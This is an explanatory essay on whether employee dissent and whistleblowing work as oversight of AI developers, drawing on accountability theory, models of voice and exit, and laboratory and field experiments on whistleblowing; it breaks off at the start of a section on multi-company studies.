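# Whether internal dissent and whistleblowing work as oversight at AI developers

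## Voice, accountability and oversight: what the words mean at an AI developer

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best known of these AI developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and builds models into its own apps; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes Grok. Employees of these companies sometimes object to their employers' decisions. Internal dissent is the general term for these objections, whether staff make them inside the company or in public. Whistleblowing is a narrower term for an insider disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act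 on it. Oversight means monitoring a decision-maker and having the power to get its decisions changed. Dissent and whistleblowing can both contribute to oversight, but they can also fail to change a decision.

Staff matter to oversight because they can see things that outsiders can't. When a developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping an attacker break into computer networks, the people who run the tests read the raw results, while outsiders get whatever summary the company decides to publish. Staff also use models well before the public learns they exist. And they know about omissions that leave almost no trace for an outsider to find, such as a second round of tests that a team dropped to meet a launch date, or a safeguard that someone meant to switch back on but didn't.

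In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholar Sonia Katyal bases a legal argument about discrimination by algorithms on this gap in knowledge between the companies that design AI and everybody else. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge that a Facebook tool let employers aim job advertisements only at men. Job seekers who missed the advertisements could hardly complain because, as their lawyer put it, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." An engineer who had worked on the tool could have known. Katyal adds that companies keep many algorithms proprietary, which shields them from scrutiny, and she proposes whistleblower protection as one remedy, alongside codes of conduct and impact statements. Her article predates ChatGPT by three years, but the gap is, if anything, wider for a model that nobody outside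 the company has used.

Insiders also have incomplete information. A large developer splits its work among many teams, so a researcher may see an alarming result but not the later test that explained it away. The researcher's objection is evidence that someone still has to check.

A concern can travel by several routes, and people often try more than one.

| Route | Who hears the concern | What the receiver can do |
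|---|---|---|
| Manager | Someone who often shares responsibility for the decision | Change the plan, pass the concern upward, or drop it |
| Internal channel (a hotline, a compliance team, a named officer) | People whom the company employs or pays | Investigate and recommend, as far as company rules allow |
| Board | Directors, who normally appoint the chief executive | Question executives, order a change, replace them |
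| Regulator or other public authority | Officials outside the company | Investigate and penalise, where a law covers the matter |
| Press | Journalists, and through them customers, investors and legislators | Publish, and so create pressure |
| Resignation | The manager, or the public if the leaver explains | Very little, beyond registering the loss |

People can raise a concern with anyone from their manager to the press. Recipients further from the manager are more independent of the executives but usually less able to follow the technical detail, and speaking to them tends to be riskier. Retaliation, the harm that people suffer for raising a concern, ranges from isolation at work to dismissal.

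### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard vocabulary for these choices comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which examines how organisations recover when their performance declines. Dissatisfied customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change the organisation by speaking up, which he called voice. Exit is the mechanism that economists know best. Customers switch to a competitor, revenue falls, and managers have a reason to find out what went wrong. Voice belongs more to politics and ranges from grumbling to organised protest. It is slower and messier than exit, but a complaint may identify the problem, while a fall in revenue shows only that one exists.

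Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first and are also the most likely to criticize. Hirschman's starting example was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. Competition did not force the railway to improve, because the shippers who cared most about good service and would have complained loudest moved to the lorries, while public money cushioned the railway against the lost revenue.

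Loyalty is the attachment that makes such people slower to leave. A loyal member need not be obedient, because loyalty gives a person a reason to stay and argue. Hirschman thought the argument carried more weight when the person could still leave, since an organisation has less to fear from critics who cannot.

Hirschman's reasoning applies fairly directly to AI developers, although he wrote mainly about customers and members. Other companies compete for experienced AI researchers, so a researcher who distrusts an employer's safety work can often find another job. The employer then loses both that person's labour and their objection. If the most worried people leave first, fewer of the remaining staff will be inclined to object to the next release. Management learns little from a silent resignation, because the same person might have left for better pay. A resignation with a public explanation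 combines exit with voice, but the person leaving can do this only once.

Later work complicates the idea that easier exit means weaker voice. *Taking Voice Seriously*, written around the book's fiftieth anniversary, treats voice as a way for leaders to learn where they have gone too far and what needs doing. It argues that leaders should respond to dissatisfaction when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, but that problems arise when leaving is possible but difficult. The article is about voucher schemes for public goods, so it applies to employment only by analogy. Still, many AI staff are plausibly in that middle position. They can find other work, but by leaving they may lose unvested company shares, access to unreleased models and whatever say they had.

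Hirschman's 1970 book treated voice as requiring time, effort and sometimes money, and exit as generally free of such burdens, apart from the pull of loyalty. Hirschman revised this in a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which argued that the burden of voice can turn into a benefit because people may value taking part for its own sake. That helps to explain why staff speak up even when the likely results alone would not justify it. It also means that how much staff speak up is a poor guide to their influence, since people who find it worthwhile may continue whether or not it affects decisions. Hirschman had already described a version of this among officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War. Some became accepted in-house dissenters, and their colleagues came to expect their objections and so could discount them.

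### What accountability adds

Accountability describes what the decision-maker has to do in return when a speaker uses voice. In everyday use, people apply the word mostly to praise organisations that seem open and well-meaning. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) proposes a narrower meaning that an observer can check. Under this definition, an actor is accountable to a forum if it must give the forum an account of what it did and why, the forum can question that account and judge it, and the judgement may have consequences for the actor. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.

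This definition excludes much of what organisations like to count as accountability. Publishing a safety report is transparency, which may give a forum the facts it needs but obliges nobody in particular to scrutinise them. Asking staff for their opinions before a decision is consultation, which Bovens regards as valuable for legitimacy but distinct from accountability, because nobody has to justify anything afterwards. A company-wide meeting at which the chief executive takes hostile questions comes closer, because it involves both explanation and debate. But the staff cannot usually reach a judgement that has any effect, and the chief executive could cancel the next meeting.

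Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences, even if the forum never imposes any, because without it someone is only volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction" because it sounds too legal. In many countries an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, cannot punish anyone but still secures redress. An audit office may only be able to expose waste, but parliament then presses the minister, who presses the agency. Consequences can also be informal. Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, lost her public standing through the publicity the process generated. By this reasoning, a safety committee with no powers of its own could still be part of an accountability relationship at an AI developer, provided that a board with powers reads its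 findings and can act on them.

The political scientist Andreas Schedler, writing in 1999, divided accountability into answerability and enforcement. Answerability is the obligation of officials to inform others about what they do and to explain it. Enforcement is the capacity to impose sanctions on officials who have violated their duties. Schedler accepted incomplete cases more readily than Bovens did, because he held that information, justification and punishment come in degrees and that an arrangement lacking one or two of them may still count as accountability. A channel that guarantees staff a reasoned reply and nothing more would be thin accountability for Schedler, but Bovens would not call it accountability. The label matters little as long as one records which parts are present. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a recent restatement, keeps the same sequence of answering,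 then debate and judgement, then positive or negative consequences.

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) argue that accountability requires recognised standards as well as information and sanctions. The parties must accept both the standards and the forum's right to apply them. A state that attacks a neighbour, or bargains with it over tariffs, may constrain it but does not hold it to account. Likewise, a rival that hires away a developer's researchers, or a customer who cancels a contract, puts pressure on the developer without judging its conduct against any agreed rule.

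The obvious candidate for a standard at an AI developer is its safety framework, the company's published rules on which tests and safeguards its models need. A third party can quickly check a claim that nobody ran a test the framework requires, but people can easily disagree about whether a model is too dangerous. However, the company wrote the framework and can rewrite it unless a law or contract prevents it.

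Grant and Keohane also ask who is entitled to hold the powerful to account, and describe two answers. In the delegation model, it is those who entrusted them with power. In the participation model, it is those affected by that power. For example, the World Bank's officers answer to supervisors and ultimately to member states, and consider themselves accountable, but campaigning groups see an institution that never answers to the poor people its policies affect. A developer's chief executive can be in the same position, answering faithfully to directors and investors but not to the people affected by a model. Staff fit awkwardly into both models, because they did not give the executives their powers and, as employees, they are normally the ones who have to answer. In most of the arrangements that matter for AI, then, staff supply information to a forum rather than form one themselves.

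The two accounts differ on vetoes. Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences. Grant and Keohane hold that accountability always operates after the fact, so they treat impeachment as the accountability mechanism and the American president's veto as part of checks and balances. The difference matters in practice when the decision is a model release, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, thousands of people have already downloaded. Judgement after such a release can help only through deterrence, because people who expect a sanction may behave better beforehand, as Grant and Keohane acknowledge. Oversight is broader than accountability and includes both the power to stop a decision and the power to penalise it later.

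### Police patrols and fire alarms

A forum also needs a way to learn that there is something to judge. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the United States Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems on their own initiative by holding hearings, reading reports and inspecting a sample of what an agency does. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and complain about them, and Congress steps in when somebody complains.

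Critics had taken the scarcity of patrols as a sign that Congress neglected its job. McCubbins and Schwartz answered that a sensible legislator would prefer alarms. Legislators on patrol spend time on agencies that have done nothing wrong, and they miss violations outside the sample they examine. Complaints direct them to problems that someone cares about, and the people complaining do much of the work of finding those problems. Writers on Congress now routinely count whistleblowers, along with interest groups and constituents, among those who sound the alarm, as the Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* does.

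Fire-alarm oversight suits AI developers because few outside bodies have the access, expertise and time to patrol them. But the metaphor assumes that someone has a duty to respond, as a fire brigade does. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that individual legislators in Congress still have to decide whether to intervene once an alarm sounds, and that scholars knew much less about those decisions than about the procedures around them. When several people could respond, each has some reason to leave the work to another. If a researcher writes to a board member, a legislator and a reporter on the same day, each may assume that one of the others will take it up.

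In 2018 Christopher Wylie, who had worked at the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, told *The Guardian* how the firm had harvested roughly 50 million Facebook profiles to target people with political advertising. Katyal describes Wylie as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement, and credits the disclosures with setting off a series of federal inquiries. Wylie and the newspaper supplied the facts, but only authorities with legal powers to investigate could compel Facebook to do anything.

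Whistleblowing can only expose problems that somebody has noticed. If everyone on a team shares the same mistaken belief about a model, nobody will report the mistake, however good the channel. A developer with excellent protection for whistleblowers would therefore still need people whose job is to look for problems.

### Five questions for any mechanism

Taken together, these texts supply a five-part test for a hotline, a board committee, a petition or a law:

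1. Does the information arrive?
2. Is the receiver independent of the people whose decision is at issue?
3. Must the company answer?
4. Does someone reach a judgement?
5. Can consequences follow?

These accounts all require information about what the actor has done. Bovens has the actor supply it, which works badly when the actor wants to leave something out. The fire alarm model addresses this problem by letting other people supply the information. The requirement that the company answer is what Bovens calls the obligation to explain and Schedler calls answerability. A deadline makes it much easier to tell whether the company has met that requirement.

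Bovens's definition of accountability does not require independence, since he allows a superior to serve as a forum. The reason for adding it comes from Grant and Keohane, who observe that delegation puts distance between the people and their representatives, so the people can judge actions they took no part in. A manager who set a launch date lacks that distance when judging it.

To judge conduct, a forum needs a standard and needs to know whose conduct it is judging. Bovens calls the difficulty of identifying who is responsible the problem of many hands. A policy passes through committees and desks, members leave before the results are known, and outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. The release of a large AI model fits this description well. An insider can often say which team dropped which test and on whose instruction, and that information may be as useful to a forum as the warning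 itself. The fifth question, on consequences, covers formal penalties, informal damage such as lost reputation, and the power to block or delay.

In an invented case, a developer plans to release a model in nine days. Its safety framework requires two rounds of tests on whether the model will help attack computer networks. Testers found little in the first round. The launch team has cancelled the second, in which testers reword requests that the model refused. A researcher tries sixty rewordings alone and gets what look like usable instructions from about twenty. The researcher thinks the release should wait and writes to a manager.

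The manager now has all the information, from someone who understands it. But the manager is responsible for the launch schedule, and so is judging a decision they helped make. No rule requires a reply. The manager may write back that the launch team has considered the matter, or may not answer at all. Nobody decides whether the company has broken its framework, and the company releases the model on the ninth day. The manager might instead read the twenty transcripts, become alarmed and postpone the launch. That would be a good result, but it would depend entirely on who the manager happened to be.

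Now suppose the company also has a three-person review body. None of its members works on products, and the chief executive cannot remove them. The researcher sends them the same transcripts. Under the company's rules, the launch team has three working days to explain in writing why it cancelled the second round. The review body compares the explanation with the framework, gives its finding to both sides, and can hold the release for up to thirty days while testers do the missing work. The answer to all five questions is now yes. The researcher may still be wrong, but the questions test the mechanism, and a good mechanism will reject some objections. For example, the second round might show that the instructions fail in practice, in which case the body would lift the hold and the model would go out a few weeks late.

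Small changes to the rules would undo most of this. If the chief executive can override the hold without giving reasons, the consequences become optional. If silence from the review body counts as clearance, a model can get through unjudged because the body was too busy to review it. If the three members own shares whose value depends on the launch, their independence is doubtful even if the organisation chart shows them as independent. Real companies' written policies differ on these details, which matter more than whether a channel exists.

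### The case for voice without sanctions

A sceptic could fairly reply that most useful dissent never reaches a review body. For example, one researcher shows another that a test measures the wrong thing, and the second fixes it because both want it to be right. This kind of persuasion is quick, takes little effort, and draws on knowledge that a committee would need days to acquire. Demanding a written reply in three days could turn a shared problem into a dispute between departments. Voice that fails four of the five questions may still improve many decisions.

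Sanctions can also discourage people from disclosing problems. Robert Behn, a scholar of public management, remarked in 2001 that the people we want to hold accountable know that accountability means punishment. The person who knows about a skipped test is often the person who skipped it. If the penalty is severe, that person has reason to stay quiet, write less down, and perhaps avoid running tests whose results might look bad later. A company that strengthens its answer to the fifth question could therefore ruin its answer to the first.

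Both points are sound and limit what the test can show, but the test is still needed. Persuasion works when people want the same thing and one of them lacks a fact. It tends to fail when a manager understands the evidence but prefers to keep the launch date, and oversight exists for such conflicts. The danger that people will hide information is a reason to choose consequences carefully. A thirty-day hold changes the decision without punishing anyone, which is one reason to prefer Bovens's neutral word, "consequences", to "sanction". The possibility of consequences may also help persuasion. Bovens notes that many actors anticipate a forum's verdict and adjust beforehand, and a manager who may have to explain a decision to the board has a reason to listen to the researcher first.

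### When one score covers both ideas

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which rate countries on the quality of their government, include a measure called "Voice and Accountability". It combines perceptions of whether citizens can take part in choosing their government with perceptions of free expression, free association and a free press. Combining them makes sense for democracies, because citizens who hear the critics can punish the government by voting it out. But a single score cannot show whether a government with a lively press also has to answer to a court or an auditor. In *Constraining Governments*, Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova name conceptual stretching as one of the obstacles to comparing accountability across countries. They built separate indices for accountability to citizens, to other state institutions, and to the media and civil society.

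A combined score would hide more at a company, because staff do not elect the executives. One developer might have frank internal message boards, open meetings and tolerance of petitions, but no body outside the chief executive's control that could demand an explanation or delay a release. Another might have a safety committee with real powers, but staff who are too nervous to tell it anything. An average could give the two similar scores, although the first needs a committee with powers and the second needs staff who are willing to speak to its committee.

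## What models and experiments say about speaking up

The simplest model of why staff speak up or keep quiet treats the decision as a bet. A person speaks if

p × V > r × C

Here p is how much speaking up raises the chance of a different outcome, and V is how much the speaker values that outcome. Similarly, r is how much speaking up raises the chance of retaliation, and C is how much the retaliation would harm the speaker.

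Suppose a researcher thinks a launch should wait for a second round of tests and would give up $400,000 to get that delay. If the researcher thinks a memo to the manager has a 5 percent chance of causing the delay, the memo is worth $20,000. But the researcher also sees a 20 percent chance that sending it would mean losing a promotion worth $150,000, an expected loss of $30,000, and so keeps quiet. If the memo went to a body that could hold the launch, and the chance of success rose to 10 percent, the memo would be worth $40,000 and the researcher would send it. The researcher would also send the original memo if the chance of retaliation were halved, because the expected loss would fall to $15,000.

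The five-part test lists the arrival of information first, but people decide whether to supply information partly by guessing what will happen afterwards. The receiver's powers therefore affect whether it hears anything.

V is also the researcher's private valuation. If a model endangers millions of people, the researcher counts the danger to themselves and the danger to others, weighted by how much they care about it, but bears all of C. Staff may therefore say less than the public would want, even when they judge every probability correctly.

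The formula omits the satisfaction of having spoken, which Hirschman came to think could be a benefit in itself. If we add this benefit to the left-hand side as B, a B of a little over $10,000 would be enough to get the memo in the example written, even if the chance that anybody acts on it stayed the same.

### Ten people and a petition

Both p and r depend on who else speaks. A company can punish one signatory more easily than two hundred. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the person's benefits from joining begin to outweigh the disadvantages.

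Suppose ten employees are considering a petition against a launch. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must sign before they will, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The employee with threshold 0 signs first, which leads the employee with threshold 1 to sign. Those two signatures are enough for the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have signed.

If the employee with threshold 1 takes out a mortgage and now wants to see two names before signing, the petition stops at one signature because nobody is willing to be second. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An executive who looked at the result would see one unhappy employee and nine contented ones, although the group is almost identical to the one that signed unanimously. If the employee with threshold 9 had moved to 10 instead, the petition would have lost only one signature.

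Macy and Evtushenko note in *Threshold Models Revised* that Granovetter moved attention from the average level of interest in a cause to its distribution. Petitions at an AI developer are therefore noisy evidence of opinion. A large petition does show that many people were willing to sign once others had, but a small one shows much less. Managers can also stop a petition without threatening anybody if they happen to reassure, early on, someone whose signature would have led others to sign.

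Organisers can get around the problem by collecting conditional promises. Each employee privately writes down how many other people would have to sign with them, and the organisers publish only when the list is long enough for everyone on it. In the second group all ten would sign, since each would be joining nine others and nobody needs more than nine.

### Bargaining with people who can leave

Staff who have organised still have to bargain with executives, and their ability to leave affects both the bargaining and the decision to organise. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, turned Hirschman's argument into a game to separate the two effects. Leaders and members disagree about a policy x, between 0 and 1, that gives members x and leaders 1 − x. If the members leave, they get m elsewhere and the leaders get l. Gehlbach assumes that m and l add up to less than 1, so there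 is always some policy that both sides prefer to the members leaving. Before the leaders set the policy, the members can exercise voice by organising, which lowers their payoff by w.

If the members don't organise, the leaders offer the least that will keep them, which is x = m. If they do organise, the two sides split the gain from staying together equally, and the policy becomes x = (1 + m − l) / 2. Organising is worth the cost when

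w < (1 − m − l) / 2

Suppose members' outside offer (m) is worth 0.3, the lab's fallback (l) is worth 0.2, and organising takes 0.2 (w) from members' payoff. Members get 0.3 if they don't organise and 0.35 if they do (0.55 minus w), so they organise. If rival employers start bidding for them and m rises to 0.5, organising would get them 0.45 (0.65 minus w). They can get 0.5 by doing nothing, so they stay silent. A good outside offer therefore improves the deal for staff who are already organised, but gives other staff less reason to organise.

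Silent members in this example are also better off than the ones who organised, so the absence of a petition doesn't prove that staff lack influence. If departures would hurt the leaders more, with l reduced from 0.2 to 0, organising is worthwhile even with the better outside offer. Gehlbach suggests the reverse case may help to explain why many Russian workers in the 1990s quietly accepted long delays in their wages. Their employers dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from people leaving.

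Threatening to leave may win an AI researcher more pay rather than a safer decision. Under this model, researchers seem to be in a strong position because they are scarce, but the model includes only a single policy. A real company can raise a researcher's pay to keep them and still launch the product.

Gehlbach also found that when loyalty makes leaving more painful, leaders can offer less, and members end up worse off even if loyalty drives them to organise. Members may gain, however, if loyalty makes campaigning feel less burdensome. Leaders always do better when organising is harder. Restricting exit has mixed effects on leaders, because members who cannot leave will accept less but have more reason to organise.

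Gehlbach acknowledges that the model leaves out differences between members. The East German government encouraged some of its loudest critics to emigrate to the West, which makes sense only if some people are more likely to organise than others. An AI developer may benefit in the same way when its most outspoken safety researchers leave on generous terms, whether or not anyone intended it.

### When a quick response exposes the reporter

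Suppose the researcher goes to an independent review body instead, and it opens an investigation the next morning. The launch team now knows that somebody talked. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem with a principal who can intervene, an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who may report the agent. The agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. The more closely interventions track reports, the more precisely the agent can tie retaliation to reporting. If the principal responds too faithfully to reports, the monitor stops making them.

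Their remedy is to make investigations depend less on whether anyone reported. Suppose, hypothetically, that retaliation costs a researcher $100,000 and an executive retaliates after every investigation. If the review body investigates every report and nothing else, reporting raises the researcher's expected loss from zero to $100,000. If it instead investigates 80 percent of reports and 30 percent of launches that nobody reported, the expected loss is $80,000 for a researcher who reports and $30,000 for one who stays quiet. Reporting then adds only $50,000, half as much as before, and an executive who carries out the threat also punishes people who never complained.

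The drawback is that one genuine report in five leads nowhere, at least for a while, which is hard to accept when a launch is nine days away. A milder version would investigate every report and add random inspections. In the example, this would still cut the extra loss to $70,000. Routine inspections also help protect people who report problems, though McCubbins and Schwartz thought such "police patrols" a poor use of legislators' time compared with "fire alarms".

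### Why the harshest penalty may be the wrong one

Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, found that severe punishment can make reports of abuse unreliable as evidence, even though it seems a natural way to make up for rare detection. They modelled one person in power who may abuse several others, each of whom can report. When the punishment is large relative to the benefit of the crime, abusing one person makes the offender less inclined to abuse another, while each potential accuser becomes more willing to report if others are likely to. People then base their reports partly on guesses about what others will do. In the model, the reports can become almost uninformative, and the probability of crime is high. The paper's proposed remedies include a lighter punishment.

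Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, asked how readily a regulator should follow up tips and how severely it should punish the wrongdoers it catches. In their model, the best policy depended on employees' motives for reporting, such as a wish to clear their conscience, concern for society or a grudge against the employer. In general, it involved neither maximal penalties nor the routine pursuit of every complaint, even when pursuing a complaint cost the regulator nothing.

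That last result makes sense given who would come forward. An employee with a bad conscience may report regardless of what happens next. A public-spirited employee may stay quiet about a small lapse if reporting it would get a colleague dismissed, while the prospect of a dismissal attracts somebody with a grudge. Raising the penalty could therefore discourage public-spirited reports and encourage malicious ones. Delaying a launch until testers finish their work gives a worried colleague what they asked for while offering little to a person who wants revenge.

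### What people predict and what they do

All these models assume that people weigh consequences before acting. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) gave 149 students at the VU University in Amsterdam an unethical request that they could obey, refuse or report. An experimenter told them about an earlier study in Rome in which six people spent time in complete isolation. All six had panicked and two had asked to stop, but the researchers had kept going. The experimenter wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked each participant to write an enthusiastic statement that would persuade their friends to take part, without mentioning the harm.

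After telling the story, which was entirely made up, the experimenter left the participant alone for three minutes to think, then moved them to a second room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from a research committee. The participant then had seven minutes to write the statement, decline, or post a form anonymously challenging the study.

The researchers described the same situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. About 65 percent said they would report the experimenter, 32 percent would refuse, and 4 percent would obey. In the laboratory, 9 percent reported, 14 percent refused, and 77 percent obeyed. Nine of the fourteen people who reported had also written the statement.

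Fear of retaliation is a poor explanation for so much compliance, because participants received €7 or course credit, had no career at stake and could report anonymously. In the formula, C was close to zero, yet most people complied. An authority in the room, a task with instructions and a few minutes to decide seem to have been enough to produce compliance. Staff at an AI developer might therefore still complete the tasks they are given even if the developer removed every threat of retaliation.

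Another possible explanation is that the experimenter had told participants a committee was already examining the study, and some may have assumed it would reach the right answer without them. Many AI staff could think the same about a company with a safety team. Under either explanation, a survey in which 65 percent of employees say they would report a danger is weak evidence that they will.

Bocchiaro and colleagues found no significant difference between the three groups on six personality traits, or between people who tended to favour joint rewards and people who favoured their own. Only fourteen people reported, so the study could have missed moderate differences. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a company can solve the problem by hiring brave people.

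### Rewards and the opinion of strangers

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) tested money and public approval as incentives for whistleblowing, with 324 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each firm had a manager and two employees, and six other people in each session played the public. The members of each firm first did tasks together to build some loyalty. The manager could then break the law to enlarge the firm's shared fund, which benefited the employees and took money from each member of the public.

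Employees said in advance whether they would report a manager who committed a crime. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions the employee also received a $5 reward for reporting, for a net gain of $2.50. In some sessions members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling, frowning or neutral face. The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the manager's crime cost the public money.

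| Share of employees willing to report | Public unaware of its losses | Public aware of its losses |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, no messages | 21% | 25% |
| No reward, messages | 6% | 22% |
| Reward, no messages | 61% | 19% |
| Reward, messages | 31% | 55% |

Rewards increased reporting in three of the four comparisons. They had no effect when the public knew about its losses but could send no messages. Butler and colleagues speculate that money may have displaced a moral motive in that case. The percentages come from groups of 14 to 28 employees, so two or three people can change a figure substantially.

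The effect of public judgement depended on what the public knew. Among employees who could earn a reward, the prospect of messages from the public raised reporting from 19 to 55 percent when the public understood the harm. It cut reporting from 61 to 31 percent when the public did not, although this second difference falls just short of statistical significance. Employees apparently expected thanks in the first case and disapproval in the second. The public was more likely to send approval when there was a reward, perhaps because people take a reward as a sign that reporting is the right thing to do.

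Many dangers at an AI developer resemble the case in which the public is unaware of the harm. Most people cannot tell what a skipped test would have found, and a researcher who goes to the press about it may appear to be attacking a popular product. The experiment suggests that publicity could deter such a researcher, and that a confidential channel matters more when outsiders cannot easily see the harm. These conclusions are tentative because political outlook also mattered. In the Santa Barbara sample, only left-leaning participants seemed to respond to the prospect of public judgement.

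### Protection can make reports less believable

Employees in that experiment could not make false accusations, and every true accusation automatically led to a penalty. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, relaxed both restrictions in an experiment with 648 participants in Hamburg. Each round involved an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a passive third party. The employer could gain 50 points by misbehaving, at the third party's expense. The employee saw what the employer had done and could ask the prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had asked, and an investigation always revealed the truth. At the end, the employer could dismiss the employee, who would then lose a 40-point wage.

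Half the employees were less productive than the replacement the employer could hire, so the employer had a reason to dismiss them regardless of whether they filed a report. In one version of the game, no employee was protected from dismissal. In another, the employer could not dismiss anyone who filed a report, even if the report was false.

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
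|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees report real misbehaviour | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees report real misbehaviour | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees report when nothing happened | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees report when nothing happened | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misbehaviour that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

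In the game without protection, employers dismissed 30 percent of the more productive employees who reported, even though each dismissal cost the employer money. Protection removed that threat, which lowered r in the formula, and reporting rose. But prosecutors trusted the reports less and investigated fewer of them, which lowered p. Detection did not improve, and employers misbehaved about as often as before.

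The prosecutors had good reason to hesitate. They lost 20 points if they ignored real misbehaviour and 10 if they investigated it. If a report was false, they lost 20 points by investigating and nothing by ignoring it. A prosecutor who cares only about money should therefore investigate when a report is more than two-thirds likely to be true. The share of reports that were true was above that threshold without protection, at 71 percent, but fell below it with protection, to 58 percent.

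That cannot be the whole explanation, though. Mechtenberg and colleagues ran another version of the game in which a report protected an employee from dismissal only if an investigation confirmed the misbehaviour. False reports became rare, and 76 percent of reports were true, more than in the game without protection. Prosecutors still investigated only 79 percent of the reports. They may have assumed that protected employees exaggerate.

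The results were somewhat better when the employer had no productivity-based reason to dismiss anyone. Protection then roughly doubled reports of real misbehaviour. Employers paired with less productive employees misbehaved 32 percent of the time, down from 50 percent, although prosecutors again followed up only 65 percent of reports. This version may be closer to conditions at an AI developer, where the people who run safety tests are rarely trying to save a job they were about to lose.

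A company can make reports easier to check, so these results are not a reason to protect fewer people. Investigating was worthwhile only when a report had a better than two-in-three chance of being true, because a needless investigation lost the prosecutor 20 points. If it had lost the prosecutor only 5, any report with a better than one-in-three chance would have been worth investigating, and reports in every version of the game met that threshold. A company might, for example, give members of a review body direct access to test logs so that they can check a claim in an afternoon.

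### Being heard without getting the raise

Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (2022), in *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice*, tested Hirschman's idea in Indian garment factories just after a pay rise that was smaller than many workers had hoped for. They asked randomly chosen workers, in an anonymous survey, about their job conditions, their supervisors and their satisfaction with the work. Those workers were afterwards less likely to quit and less often absent than colleagues who did not get the survey. The effect was strongest among those most disappointed by the rise.

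Surveying workers for their views reduced quitting, even though the pay decision that had disappointed them did not change. Both groups were subject to that decision, so a better raise cannot explain the difference. Some workers may have expected the survey to lead to improvements later, which would make staying a reasonable bet (p). Others may have valued being asked (B).

This result is good for the employer and may have been good for the workers too. But a company could set up a channel, see fewer resignations, and take this as proof that the channel works as oversight, even though no decision has changed. Lower turnover could even reduce pressure on executives, since departures are one of the things that make them reconsider. Staff satisfaction and retention therefore don't measure whether a channel at an AI developer provides oversight.

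### From small stakes to AI researchers

The percentages from the Hamburg experiment don't carry over to AI researchers, and they could be either too high or too low. Participants whose employer dismissed them lost less than €3. An AI researcher may lose unvested shares worth more than a year's salary, along with the goodwill of people who will be hiring in the same small field for decades, which should make researchers more cautious than the students were. But some researchers joined their companies because they worry about the technology, and they may care far more about the outcome than a student who learned the rules an hour earlier cares about a stranger's loss.

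The study of garment workers has an advantage over laboratory experiments because the workers had real jobs and a real grievance. But the grievance was about their own pay, and a chance to comment may soothe employees who feel underpaid without doing anything for those who think their company is about to release something dangerous.

Anonymity probably protects AI researchers less than it protected the students in Amsterdam. Mechtenberg and colleagues note the argument that a formal promise of anonymity may give little protection where only a few people knew about the misbehaviour. If four people ran a test, the launch team can guess who reported a problem with it.

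The largest difference is in what people know. The Hamburg employee saw the misbehaviour, and an investigation settled the matter. An AI researcher often has only a forecast, such as a one-in-four chance that a model will help someone carry out a serious attack. The researcher from the start of this section, who would pay $400,000 for a delay, might have paid $1.6 million if the danger were certain. Doubt reduces V but not the penalty for speaking. People with uncertain warnings will therefore tend to be the first to stay silent, even though a board might well want to hear about a one-in-four chance of disaster.

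A forecast also doesn't fit the categories of true and false reports. A warning of a one-in-four chance of harm may have been correct even if the company launches the model and nothing bad happens. A board that counts it as a false alarm will trust the next warning less, much as the prosecutors did, and will have far fewer than thirty rounds to correct that mistake. The experiments apply most directly to the part of a warning that somebody can check now, such as whether the safety framework required a second round of tests and whether anyone ran it.

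## What studies of many companies show about when dissent changes policy

Records from real companies are better evidence than experiments of how people behave when their careers are at stake. But the companies that had hotlines and the employees who spoke up were not chosen at random, and many cases are on record only because someone made them public.

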